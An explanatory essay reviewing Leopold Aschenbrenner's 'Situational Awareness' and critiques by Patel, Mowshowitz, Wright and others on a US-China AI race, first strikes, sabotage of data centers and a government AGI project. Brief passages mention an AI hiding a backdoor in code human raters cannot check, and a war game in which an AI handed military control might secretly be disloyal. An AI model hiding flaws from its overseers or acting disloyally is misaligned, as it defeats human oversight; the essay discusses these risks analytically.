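# Does racing China make an AI catastrophe more likely? Objections to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, and the replies

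## Aschenbrenner's argument that a US lead makes AI safer

*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays on AI that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. In about 165 pages, he argues that machines far more capable than people will probably exist by 2030, that the first state to control them will be able to dominate all others, and that the United States must therefore reach them well ahead of China. The essays are among the best-known examples of race framing, which describes AI development chiefly as a contest that the United States or China must win. Critics answer that such a contest could itself cause a war, a loss of control over AI, or tyranny. Aschenbrenner thinks nearly the opposite, that a large American lead is the main thing that could make the technology safe to build.

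Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, citing a leak of internal information, according to Fortune. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a routine planning document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for a memo calling the company's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denies this. Alongside the essays, he launched a hedge fund that bet on the AI boom, which gave him a financial stake in part of the thesis. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, the fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and sold its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel before returning with a $400 million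 bet. Hedgeweek reports that he is exploring plans to rebuild the fund (*Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid jump from AGI to superintelligence, driven by AI systems doing AI research. Alignment means getting AI systems to act reliably as their developers intend, so even a dictator could own a perfectly aligned AI. A lead is how much sooner one side would reach a given level of AI than the other. A decisive advantage is a technological edge large enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.

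### Why he thinks the United States must win

Aschenbrenner makes the core of his case in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", which relies on earlier chapters for its forecasts. The case has five premises.

1. AGI may arrive around 2027. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* Aschenbrenner extends two trend lines. The computing power that goes into the largest models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year (roughly a factor of three), and better algorithms add about as much again. Together that makes a factor of ten a year, or ten thousand over the four years from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2027. On top come gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks on a computer. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 also took four years, and he likens it to a preschooler growing into a bright high-school student. Another step of that size would, he thinks,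 produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job. He calls the date "strikingly plausible" and admits to very large error bars.

2. An intelligence explosion would follow. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* contains a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Tens of millions of AI chips in 2027 could generate about a trillion tokens (word fragments) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that output equals the thinking of some 200 million people, or 100 million after setting half the chips aside for experiments. Aschenbrenner does not expect a million times more researchers to mean a million times faster progress, because they would all be waiting for the same chips to run their experiments. He assumes a speed-up of ten, enough to pack a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The figure is a judgement, which he supports by noting that careful machines would waste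 fewer experiments on bugs and bad ideas. Perhaps the most compelling counterargument he has heard comes from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning don't contribute more to the leading labs' progress.

3. A lead of a year or more would give a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and time to dig in, which normally obliges an attacker to bring three to five times the defender's numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the result down to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, early stealth aircraft and the like. Superintelligence,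 he expects, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and at that rate two or three calendar years are worth the whole gap between the coalition and Iraq. If the explosion is fast, mere months might do. He goes further and says that the leader could disarm a nuclear power, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot-built interceptors for any missile that still got off the ground. Here the Gulf War helps him much less. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could afford to miss a few tanks. An attacker who missed a single missile submarine could lose several cities.

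4. China can compete. Chip controls, the US restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, have Aschenbrenner's approval but do not reassure him much. In 2024 he judged Huawei's AI chip only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's equivalent, and he expected electricity to become the tighter limit. The trillion-dollar data center he foresees would draw 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. What China lacked was the best algorithms, and those it could steal. He thinks the American edge in methods might be worth a data center 10 or even 100 times larger, yet a spy could pass on the recipe in an hour's phone call. Theft of model weights would be worse. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief who took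 the weights of an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion at once, even from far behind.

5. A dictatorship with superintelligence could become permanent. Past tyrannies depended on people: soldiers who might refuse to shoot, officials who might come to have doubts. An army and police force of obedient robots would remove that weakness, and surveillance with near-perfect lie detection would find the dissenters. No Gorbachev would ever have risen through such a system, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a long interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He added that his great-grandmother, who grew up under the Nazis and then lived in East Germany, was almost 60 before she lived in a free country. His complaint against the Chinese Communist Party does not rest on certainty about his own values. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are,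 and wants a world that can go on correcting its mistakes.

If all five premises hold, they are almost enough to show that the US should try to win the race, because losing would leave it at the mercy of the Chinese Communist Party, perhaps permanently.

### What a lead buys

So far this is a familiar hawkish argument. The more unusual part concerns safety.

Aschenbrenner does not think anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. The standard method when he wrote, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate an AI system's answers and then trains the system toward the answers they rated highly. It works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. In *Superalignment* he imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater wouldn't know whether the code hides a security backdoor. He is optimistic that, given time,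 researchers can solve this problem by first aligning systems somewhat smarter than people and then using those systems to help align still smarter ones. But an intelligence explosion would take away that time, because developers could go from systems they can check to systems they can't within a year, and their first serious failure might already be a catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that "the riskiest situation" is a neck-and-neck race in which the United States and China are months apart. He would much prefer a lead like that of the American atomic bomb project, whose German competitor was years behind.

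In the essays, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of two months with a lead of two years. Suppose that halfway through the intelligence explosion the American developers see warning signs and want to pause for six months of alignment research. With a 24-month lead, they can do so and still be 18 months ahead, which by his own reckoning is probably decisive. With a two-month lead, the same pause leaves them four months behind a rival who may use the advantage against them. So they will not pause, and neither will the Chinese developers, who can make the same calculation.

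Aschenbrenner argues that the US could "cash in" parts of its lead to make AI safer. It could delay development, or continue but move a large share of its computing power from making systems more capable to making them reliable. He rates misaligned superintelligence as "probably not the biggest AI risk" and worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and lasting authoritarian rule. He would therefore also want months to build defences against a newly invented weapon, or to give officials time to think.

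The argument works only if the US still has its lead when developers want to use it to pause, and a single theft of model weights could eliminate that lead. A two-year lead would make a pause possible, but it wouldn't make developers likely to choose one. Aschenbrenner complains that no lab has shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner also wants to use the lead to end the race. He dismisses an early treaty as "fanciful", because breakout (secretly or suddenly leaving the agreement to gain an advantage) would be too tempting when a lead of a few months could be decisive. He would negotiate later, once it is clear that the United States will win.

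At that point the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs or use superintelligence offensively against them, and it would share the technology's peaceful benefits. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects, accept limits on uses with military potential and follow common safety rules. Aschenbrenner models the deal on Atoms for Peace and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power. American military strength backed that arrangement. He calls this the only path that has been shown to work.

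Aschenbrenner's offer to China is partly meant to prevent a first strike, an attack by sabotage or force to stop a rival before it gains a decisive advantage. He expects the incentive for such attacks to be "tremendous", since the side that is behind would have only a short time to disable the leader's data centers before the gap became permanent. The offer gives that side something to lose by attacking. But it has to come after China has given up hope of winning and before China attacks, when China would have the least power to make Washington keep its promises.

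### The government project

Aschenbrenner does not believe that private companies could keep a lead or would use it well. In *The Project* he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have taken charge of AGI development in some form. He pictures a joint venture in which AI labs and cloud-computing companies work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon, and he doesn't insist on nationalisation. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would pay for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Democratic allies would join under an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent.

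Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify a government project. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China, if it made the theft its top priority, could probably still steal AGI weights even after a crash security programme by the labs, and that only something close to a government project would bring the odds down to single digits. He argues that the state can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centers like military bases and call on the National Security Agency. He also argues that companies have the wrong incentives. A lab that slows down by 10% for strict security loses ground to its American competitors, so it underinvests in security, even though the country would be far better off with labs that moved at 90% speed and kept their secrets than with labs that moved at full speed and had everything stolen.

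Rivalry among the American labs would also reduce the time available for safety work. A lab that is two years ahead of China but only two months ahead of an American competitor could not pause for six months without falling behind. Pooling the labs' scientists and "every GPU we can find", as Aschenbrenner puts it, would give the merged project more computing power and end the domestic race.

Someone would then have to decide when to stop. Aschenbrenner imagines that alignment tests come back ambiguous just as intelligence shows that China has stolen the weights, and asks who should decide whether to delay for three months. He does not want the decision left to a chief executive, who he thinks might by then have the power to overthrow the government. He prefers a single chain of command under the institutions that already control nuclear weapons, with congressional involvement and Senate confirmation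 for key officials. He is not confident that the government would be competent, and claims only that leaving superintelligence to startups is closer to "praying for the best".

### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner says that his main claim about the project is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that it will happen whether or not anyone likes it. The whole series contains both forecasts and advice, which are easy to confuse because he writes both in the future tense. He predicts that AGI will come soon, that the Chinese Communist Party will grasp its importance and mount an all-out effort, and that Washington will take control. He recommends that the United States win by a wide margin, guard its secrets, build its data centers at home or in allied democracies, and spend part of the lead on safety.

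A critic can accept all of Aschenbrenner's predictions and still hold that trying to win the race makes disaster more likely. Other critics criticize the forecast of a race itself. Fortune quotes a former strategist in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement influential in AI safety research, who said that the narrative of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Aschenbrenner's own account leaves room for that worry. In 2024 he thought that China's leaders had probably not yet understood what AGI would mean. He expected them to realize it largely by seeing American progress, such as rapidly growing AI revenue, trillion-dollar data centers and the first automation of software engineering. If China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint only shortens the US lead and makes a two-month lead more likely. But American haste could also shorten the lead if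 it is what prompts China to race.

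## Dwarkesh Patel's objections and Aschenbrenner's answers

Patel published his interview with Aschenbrenner alongside the essays in June 2024. They are friends, and Varun (2026) reports in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* that they now share office space. Patel said at the outset that he had learned much of what he knew about AI from Aschenbrenner, and he introduced his doubts about China by saying he might not disagree in the end. Over four and a half hours, he questions Aschenbrenner's claims more than he opposes them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the conversation point by point in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* and pressed harder. He calls Aschenbrenner "a worthy opponent" and thinks he is dangerously overoptimistic about alignment.

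### Why not cooperate from the start?

Patel said humanity's distant descendants will only faintly remember China and America. He therefore asked why the United States should begin from rivalry when it could first approach China cooperatively.

Aschenbrenner replied that he would like that, but doubted that any agreement would hold. His argument draws on nuclear arms control and depends on how much a side could gain by cheating.

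Under a treaty that cuts the number of nuclear weapons from 60,000 to 10,000 (his round figures), a country that secretly builds up to 20,000 gains almost nothing, because its rival can still destroy it in return. A rogue state that goes from no weapons to one doesn't change much either, so nobody has much reason to cheat or to fear that others will. But if a treaty cuts the number to zero, the first country to build a single bomb can threaten everyone, and nobody can threaten it back. Every government has to worry that another has already started building one, and the obvious precaution is to start too.

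Aschenbrenner thinks that AI on the verge of an intelligence explosion resembles the world with zero weapons. If both countries agreed to slow down at that point, whichever broke the agreement and got three months ahead might win everything. A footnote in *Situational Awareness* extends the point to any agreement that leaves very few weapons or comes amid rapid technological change, and cites the arms limits that followed the First World War. He gave Patel the example of the Luftwaffe. With the rest of Europe disarmed, Germany could build a dominant air force fairly easily through a crash programme.

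The argument is good if three months are decisive. At the tenfold research speed that Aschenbrenner assumes, three months would be worth two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress. That is a lot, but far less than the 20 to 30 years that he credits for the Gulf War victory. He told Patel that he was "pretty confident" that a two-year lead with robots would be decisive, and less sure how easily a decisive advantage would come before that. So his case against a treaty relies on the more doubtful of his two military forecasts. He could answer that the treaty would be under the same strain if each government merely suspected, even wrongly, that the other could win with a three-month lead.

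His answer also concerns the last months before superintelligence, whereas Patel had asked how to start talks. The two governments could begin years earlier, with matters on which cheating gains little. Mowshowitz makes this complaint too, saying that nobody will know whether a deal is possible unless someone tries to "pick up the phone". He adds that the instability depends on what each country would do with an advantage. A government that mainly wants to avoid being dominated has less to gain from breakout than one that wants to dominate. If cooperation proves impossible, he thinks American unwillingness is the more likely reason. The two governments have since talked at least once. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026 that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI, though China's own record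 of the meeting gives little detail.

Aschenbrenner would even keep alignment methods secret from China, because the methods could help a dictator control his machines. Mowshowitz calls this a good way to ensure "zero cooperation" and says it is pointless. If China can steal American secrets, it will steal these as well, and if it can't, on Aschenbrenner's account it loses the race anyway. Secrecy would also leave any Chinese project with worse safety methods, and the results would affect Americans too.

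The nuclear arithmetic explains why Aschenbrenner wants to make his offer to China later. A rival who is 24 months behind and gains three months by cheating is still 21 months behind. Patel doubted that China would get a credible promise at that stage. Aschenbrenner replied that AI systems would help with enforcement, and he imagined an agreed ratio of computing power that "opposing AIs or whatever" would police. If that would work later, this raises the question of whether people with satellites could enforce a cruder limit sooner.

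### Watching the data centers

Patel proposed roughly that. The historian Richard Rhodes had once argued to him for abolishing nuclear weapons, because if any country began to rearm, the others would have about six months to agree on an invasion. Patel hadn't believed this, but he thought AI might be an easier case. Nuclear weapons can be hidden in submarines, bunkers and mountains, while a huge data center stays in one place, shows up in satellite images and draws enormous power. Other countries could detect cheating and, if necessary, stop it with a cruise missile.

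Aschenbrenner did not dispute that they could see it. He replied that this vulnerability makes the period so dangerous. Just after an intelligence explosion, the leading country would have vastly superhuman AI running in a few buildings, but it would not yet have the robot factories or new weapons to defend them. A rival would then be most tempted to strike first. The only protection he could think of was a threat of nuclear retaliation, like the threats Eisenhower and Kennedy used to defend West Berlin. He called it "a terrible option" and said it was "kind of insane" that the Berlin version went well.

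Patel and Aschenbrenner both describe the threat of a missile strike on a data center. Under a treaty with agreed limits, that threat would help to enforce the agreement, but without one, countries would be tempted to strike first. Aschenbrenner's answer shows how bad things could be without a treaty, which isn't an argument against having one. Defending data centers with nuclear weapons, as he proposes, would also rule out Patel's remedy, because nobody could then enforce an agreement by bombing them.

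Patel's proposal has a weakness that Aschenbrenner did not exploit. Satellite images can show a building but not what the chips inside are computing, and a country could start an intelligence explosion on chips it already runs. In an earlier exchange that Mowshowitz recounts, Patel came close to making this point himself. He suggested that a lab with an automated AI researcher would at first use it only for more AI research, so outsiders might notice nothing until everything happened at once. Aschenbrenner expected a more gradual and visible change, and Mowshowitz sided with Patel. Inspectors would therefore need a way to check what the chips are computing, which researchers are still working on. Mowshowitz offers no foolproof method, saying only that people have barely explored the question and that anyone who believed anything like Aschenbrenner's forecast would be crazy not to try very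 hard.

A nuclear threat would not deter every attack either. Aschenbrenner told Patel that China could sabotage a data center in ways nobody could trace, and Patel cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. Aschenbrenner agreed, and said the United States should be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project". He expects China to be tempted by a first strike and wants the United States to prepare one of its own. If Chinese intelligence discovered those preparations, China would have one more reason to strike early.

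### Taiwan and the way to a clear lead

The United States gets its most advanced AI chips from Taiwan, which lies just off the Chinese coast. Patel asked why the race wouldn't provoke China to invade Taiwan or blow up a data center in Arizona. He argued that an American win was the worst outcome for China's leaders, and that America was on course to win anyway.

Aschenbrenner largely conceded the point, saying they "might just blow it up". He said specialists on Taiwan already regarded the late 2020s as the time of greatest risk, because American naval capacity would be at a low point just when China wanted its forces to be ready. He compared the situation with Taiwan's chips to a Cold War in which all the world's uranium lay in Berlin, and added, "God help us all." In *Situational Awareness* he sees "a real chance" that the last stage of the race takes place during a world war.

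Mowshowitz notes that China might want Taiwan for nationalist reasons, whatever happens with chips. If so, some of the risk of war would exist without an AI race and shouldn't be blamed on Aschenbrenner's plan. The race could still lead China to invade sooner, and Robert Wright argues that American chip controls make an invasion more likely.

Aschenbrenner wants to end the danger by making the outcome of the race obvious to both sides. He told Patel that this would require AI labs whose secrets are safe and a 100-gigawatt computing cluster in the United States. Elsewhere in the interview he dates that cluster to about 2030. He expects AGI sooner, on a cluster a tenth of the size, and the intelligence explosion perhaps a year after that, when the larger cluster is "almost finished". On this schedule, the explosion begins before the United States has what he says it needs for a clear lead.

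The order matters because China would have most reason to attack after its leaders saw that they were losing and while an attack could still change the result. In a footnote on first strikes, Aschenbrenner says this period ends once the country in the lead has turned superintelligence into a physical advantage, such as impenetrable missile defence or swarms of drones, which takes time. Yet his deal requires China's leaders to know that they will lose, and whatever convinces them would also start the period of danger. Keeping the lead secret might prevent this, but it wouldn't persuade China to negotiate, and a cluster that uses more than a fifth of current US electricity production would be hard to hide.

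So I don't expect Aschenbrenner's plan to reach a clear lead without passing through the dangerous period. His best defence is that a close race is also dangerous, because it gives both governments reason to strike.

Aschenbrenner's two other statements about timing make the passage look narrower. He told Patel in 2024 that the secrets "probably won't be locked down", though he also said a deal with China was possible only if they were. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the labs are still far from secure against a state, and that it makes no sense to push ahead until that changes. Harjas cites a startup, Hacktron, that broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. In the essays, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030, but in an investor letter of November 2026 he expected it in 2028, as Dina (2026)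 reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

Mowshowitz also questions what the lead would be worth, which Patel hardly did. Extra months near the end would prevent a catastrophe only if alignment is moderately difficult, because developers won't need them if it is easy and they won't be enough if it is very hard. Mowshowitz accepts that a buffer could turn a substantial number of disasters into successes, but he fears that alignment is much harder than the ordinary engineering problem Aschenbrenner takes it to be. He also sees a problem that would remain even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Rival people and countries would be under pressure to hand more and more decisions to their AIs, because anyone who didn't would fall behind. Aschenbrenner mostly describes the years after the crisis as a return to normal life with much faster growth.

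### Superintelligence under one government

Patel said the reason for beating China was to keep a top-down authoritarian system from controlling the future. If the United States wins by putting the most important technology in history under a top-down government project, he asked, "what's the point?" He would rather have private companies build AI under stricter security rules and sell it widely, so that McDonald's, JP Morgan and any startup can all benefit, much as the gains of the Industrial Revolution spread.

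Aschenbrenner thinks this picture of dispersed power is a fantasy. He says that when the largest clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars, there will be two or three leading companies, and one of them may be six months ahead. Its chief executive would hold the most powerful weapon ever made. Patel pointed out that the owner of a modern fertiliser factory could have blown up ancient Rome, and that private firms control plenty of vital resources without disaster. Aschenbrenner answered that a company with superintelligence, unlike a fertiliser maker, could quite plausibly overthrow the US government.

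Aschenbrenner calls his argument for the state Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of inherited institutions. The US military could already kill every civilian in the country, he says, but courts, laws, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept such power in check for more than 200 years. In his view, the special governance structure of an AI company collapsed at its first test. He means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. Aschenbrenner counts Congress and allied governments as further checks. In *Situational Awareness* he notes that Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, and says this should not happen again.

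This seems to me fairly strong as a comparison between a president and a chief executive, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection, because a president with superintelligence could stage the same coup. Patel expected Donald Trump to win the 2024 election and said he would worry about Trump as much as about any company with a year's lead. He added that American institutions had nearly broken several times, and that 80 years without a nuclear war do not prove the risk was low.

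Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship makes his position harder to defend. The obedient robot soldiers he fears in Chinese hands would also weaken American checks and balances, which depend partly on people who can refuse an order. Two centuries of good behaviour by a human army are weak evidence about an army of machines that obey whoever gives the orders. Aschenbrenner would program the machines to follow the Constitution, as generals must. Mowshowitz says this would fail even if it worked technically, but he gives no argument, leaving the proof as "an exercise to the reader". He makes a better point when he asks whether Congress and the courts would hold the keys to the system and, if not, how they would stop anyone who did. Aschenbrenner granted later in the interview that a country with AI police and an AI military would need something like a new constitution, but he did not say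 what would be in it.

Aschenbrenner also had no answer on who would share in the wealth. He expects the companies in the project to turn to civilian products once the crisis has passed, as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. Patel asked why they would bother, since Boeing needed customers, whereas an organisation with superintelligence and robot factories would need nothing that anyone else could sell it. Aschenbrenner replied, "I don't know. That'll be rough."

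Merging rival labs in the middle of a race might also slow them down, which would shrink the American lead that the project is meant to protect. Patel said that the one part of America's Covid response that worked, the vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed, was mainly a private effort. Aschenbrenner replied that his project would look much like Warp Speed, and that Google had merged its own two AI labs without much harm. The more details Mowshowitz heard, the more the project sounded to him like a private effort that hands its results to the government.

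Aschenbrenner's case does not depend entirely on China. He said the labs would need protection against Russia, Iran and North Korea even without a great rival, though he allowed that the state could have done less in 2005, when America had no serious competitor. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, sees a contradiction between his optimism about alignment and his demand for wartime custody of the technology. I think the two are consistent, because Aschenbrenner is optimistic only if researchers get enough time, and he doubts that competing startups would give it to them.

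Patel warned that a rush to save the free world with AI might end with "an American AI Leviathan". He compared it to the Second World War, which Britain entered to protect Poland and which ended with the Soviet Union occupying half of Europe. Aschenbrenner replied that many unfortunate things would happen and that he was "just hoping we make it through". He then returned to the dangers of a breakneck race between companies. That may show that the alternative is worse, but it doesn't make the Leviathan less likely.

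Patel's fallback position was to wait because, he said, nationalisation is very hard to undo and nobody yet knew whether the step from AGI to superintelligence would take one year or many. Aschenbrenner did not want to nationalise anything the next day, and expected the government to act too late, as it had with Covid. By the end, their views were quite close. Patel still preferred the market, but conceded that things would look different if AI could replace a researcher as good as Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT, and if nothing else was holding back superintelligence. "I'm somewhat on the way there," he said. Aschenbrenner's own signal for "crunch time" was an automated AI researcher, which is almost the same condition.

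They still differ on how much warning the government needs. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says it needs a couple of years to secure the labs, prepare officials and get a merged project working, so waiting for the automated researcher would leave too little time. The idea of a government project has gained some official support. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

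Aschenbrenner has continued to defend his thesis in public. The abstract of his September 2024 Stanford talk repeats the essays' claims about China and their forecast of a government project. The forecasts in his November 2026 letter leave less time for such a project. 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, gives his forecast that Anthropic's Claude will automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, with a superhuman AI researcher by the end of that year. He admits that he assumed the curve behind the Claude figures rather than fitting it to data. If the curve is right, the signal that he and Patel agreed on is about a year away, but the preparations he wants take two years.

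## Robert Wright and other critics: the race itself as the danger

Robert Wright rejects the starting point of Aschenbrenner's plan, that the United States should treat AI as a contest with China. Wright is an American journalist who has written books on evolution, game theory and Buddhism and publishes the *Nonzero* newsletter. Before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Wright (2023) urged the United States, in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, to draw China into an international effort to guide the technology. He compared the policy change this would require to the start of containment in 1947.

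Wright discussed Aschenbrenner by name with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in November 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*. He said the essays leave their basic assumptions unstated and lack the knowledge of world affairs he would want from someone recommending "something that may get the world blown up". His most specific objection is to the offer to China. He says the United States would spend years making China hate it and then announce, "actually, we're nice guys". He also doubts that Washington could carry out so subtle a plan, because it changes presidents too often to follow one strategy for years. Aschenbrenner published under Joe Biden, and any offer would now fall to Donald Trump or a successor.

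Wright aims many of his other remarks at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain the upper hand in AI and then share its benefits with rivals who "give up competing with democracies". Wright complains that Amodei never says what China would have to give up. This complaint applies less to Aschenbrenner, who says China would have to abandon its own superintelligence projects.

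### If both sides believe the winner takes all

Robert Wright discusses his book *The God Test* on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal-affairs site Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). He warns that near the end of a race, a government two or three months behind might launch a nuclear first strike against its rival. He says he doesn't know whether superintelligence would make so short a lead decisive, but his argument requires only that both governments believe it would.

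He was answering Amodei, but his objection also applies to Aschenbrenner. Each official in Washington or Beijing who comes to believe that a short lead is decisive makes a first strike a little more likely, even if Amodei and Aschenbrenner are wrong about the military facts.

Labenz had just seen a version of this in a four-hour war game at a conference in Berkeley, set in 2027. The players had the United States slightly ahead. China, realizing that it would soon have no options left, went to war over Taiwan, and the players guessed that each side had roughly even odds of winning. The American president then handed control of the military to an AI system, which won the war. A secret dice roll at the start had determined whether the system was loyal, and the players learned only at the end that it was. A game like this can show only how informed people expect governments to behave.

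Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share Wright's fear of a race but give reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and a country seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over something that looks as harmless as a computing project. But they think this restraint could fail if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They also write that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war. That is a little unfair, since he discusses first strikes at length, but his plan does depend on China not launching one.

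### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They support chip controls and want the United States to compete hard in AI weapons and chip manufacturing.

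They still oppose the crash programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. Satellites would easily spot the site, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and a large share of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would also not wait for the result. It would have reason to stop the project early, because a superintelligence would leave China at the Americans' mercy if they kept control of it and would harm everyone, including China, if they lost control.

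Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to disable its AI project, so no state makes the bid. Rivals would begin with spying, then move to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting the training process so the finished system performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying the data center wouldn't help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

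To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centers far from cities, and let inspectors check whether a project is an ordinary commercial service or a bid for superintelligence. They also want both sides to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept each superpower vulnerable by limiting missile defences.

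In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, a March 2025 post that introduced his interview with Hendrycks, Wright doubts that this would be stable. He thinks the rules are much fuzzier than in nuclear deterrence. Everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, but governments may disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. Deterrence would work only if each government understood which of its actions the other found threatening, and Wright thinks the United States has historically been very bad at this. For example, he suspects that China finds the chip controls, which all three authors support, more threatening than American officials realize.

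Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. A government with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait until an attack has happened and still retaliate, but sabotage is useless once the rival has superintelligence. A worried government would therefore have to act early and on incomplete intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts it as an advantage that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. But officials who mistake sabotage for a software bug learn nothing about their rival's resolve, and will probably fix the bug and carry on. The authors' best defence is that the alternatives are worse, because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

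### Chip controls and Taiwan

Wright directs his argument about Taiwan at the Biden administration, which imposed the chip controls. A few years earlier, American and Chinese firms both got their best AI chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A war would very likely have stopped production. American forces might have bombed the factories if they were losing, and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could have crippled the factories by withdrawing its support. Both countries would have lost their supply, so both had a reason to avoid war.

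The controls then cut China off from the best chips, except those it could get on the black market, while the United States and its allies kept buying them. A war that destroys the factories would now hurt China less than before and the United States just as much. The controls have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, which might leave it better supplied than the West with the next tier of chips, such as those in smartphones. In his 2025 post, Wright adds that if the United States seemed close to AGI and well ahead, destroying the factories could become a Chinese aim in itself.

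Wright says nobody can argue with the game theory. He is probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is much less clear. On The Cognitive Revolution, he himself named sanctions, a struggling economy and diplomatic costs as reasons for China not to invade. Labenz pointed out that Taiwan also makes many of the ordinary chips used in products such as cars, so China would still lose a good deal. Labenz also relayed Mowshowitz's explanation for why the factories are still standing: China's leaders don't yet believe in their gut that superintelligence is coming. If so, the danger to Taiwan will grow as they come to believe it, even if chip exports never change.

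Washington has also loosened the controls several times since Wright first made the argument. Rendall and colleagues note that Nvidia may now ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Such sales restore part of China's stake in the factories, but they also give Chinese developers more computing power, which shortens the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work. A hawk could accept Wright's logic and still support the controls, arguing that a longer lead prevents more disasters than a weaker deterrent causes. Wright does not estimate either effect.

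### Haste, and dangers that cross borders

Wright expects AI to disrupt jobs, family life and national security faster than people can adapt, even if no AI system turns on its makers. When companies object that regulation would slow them down, he would answer that this is "a feature, not a bug". Fear of China makes it hard to persuade people of that. Wright thinks some people in Silicon Valley use China as a convenient argument against regulation, though he considers Amodei sincere. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among the critics of regulation who warn of falling behind competitors.

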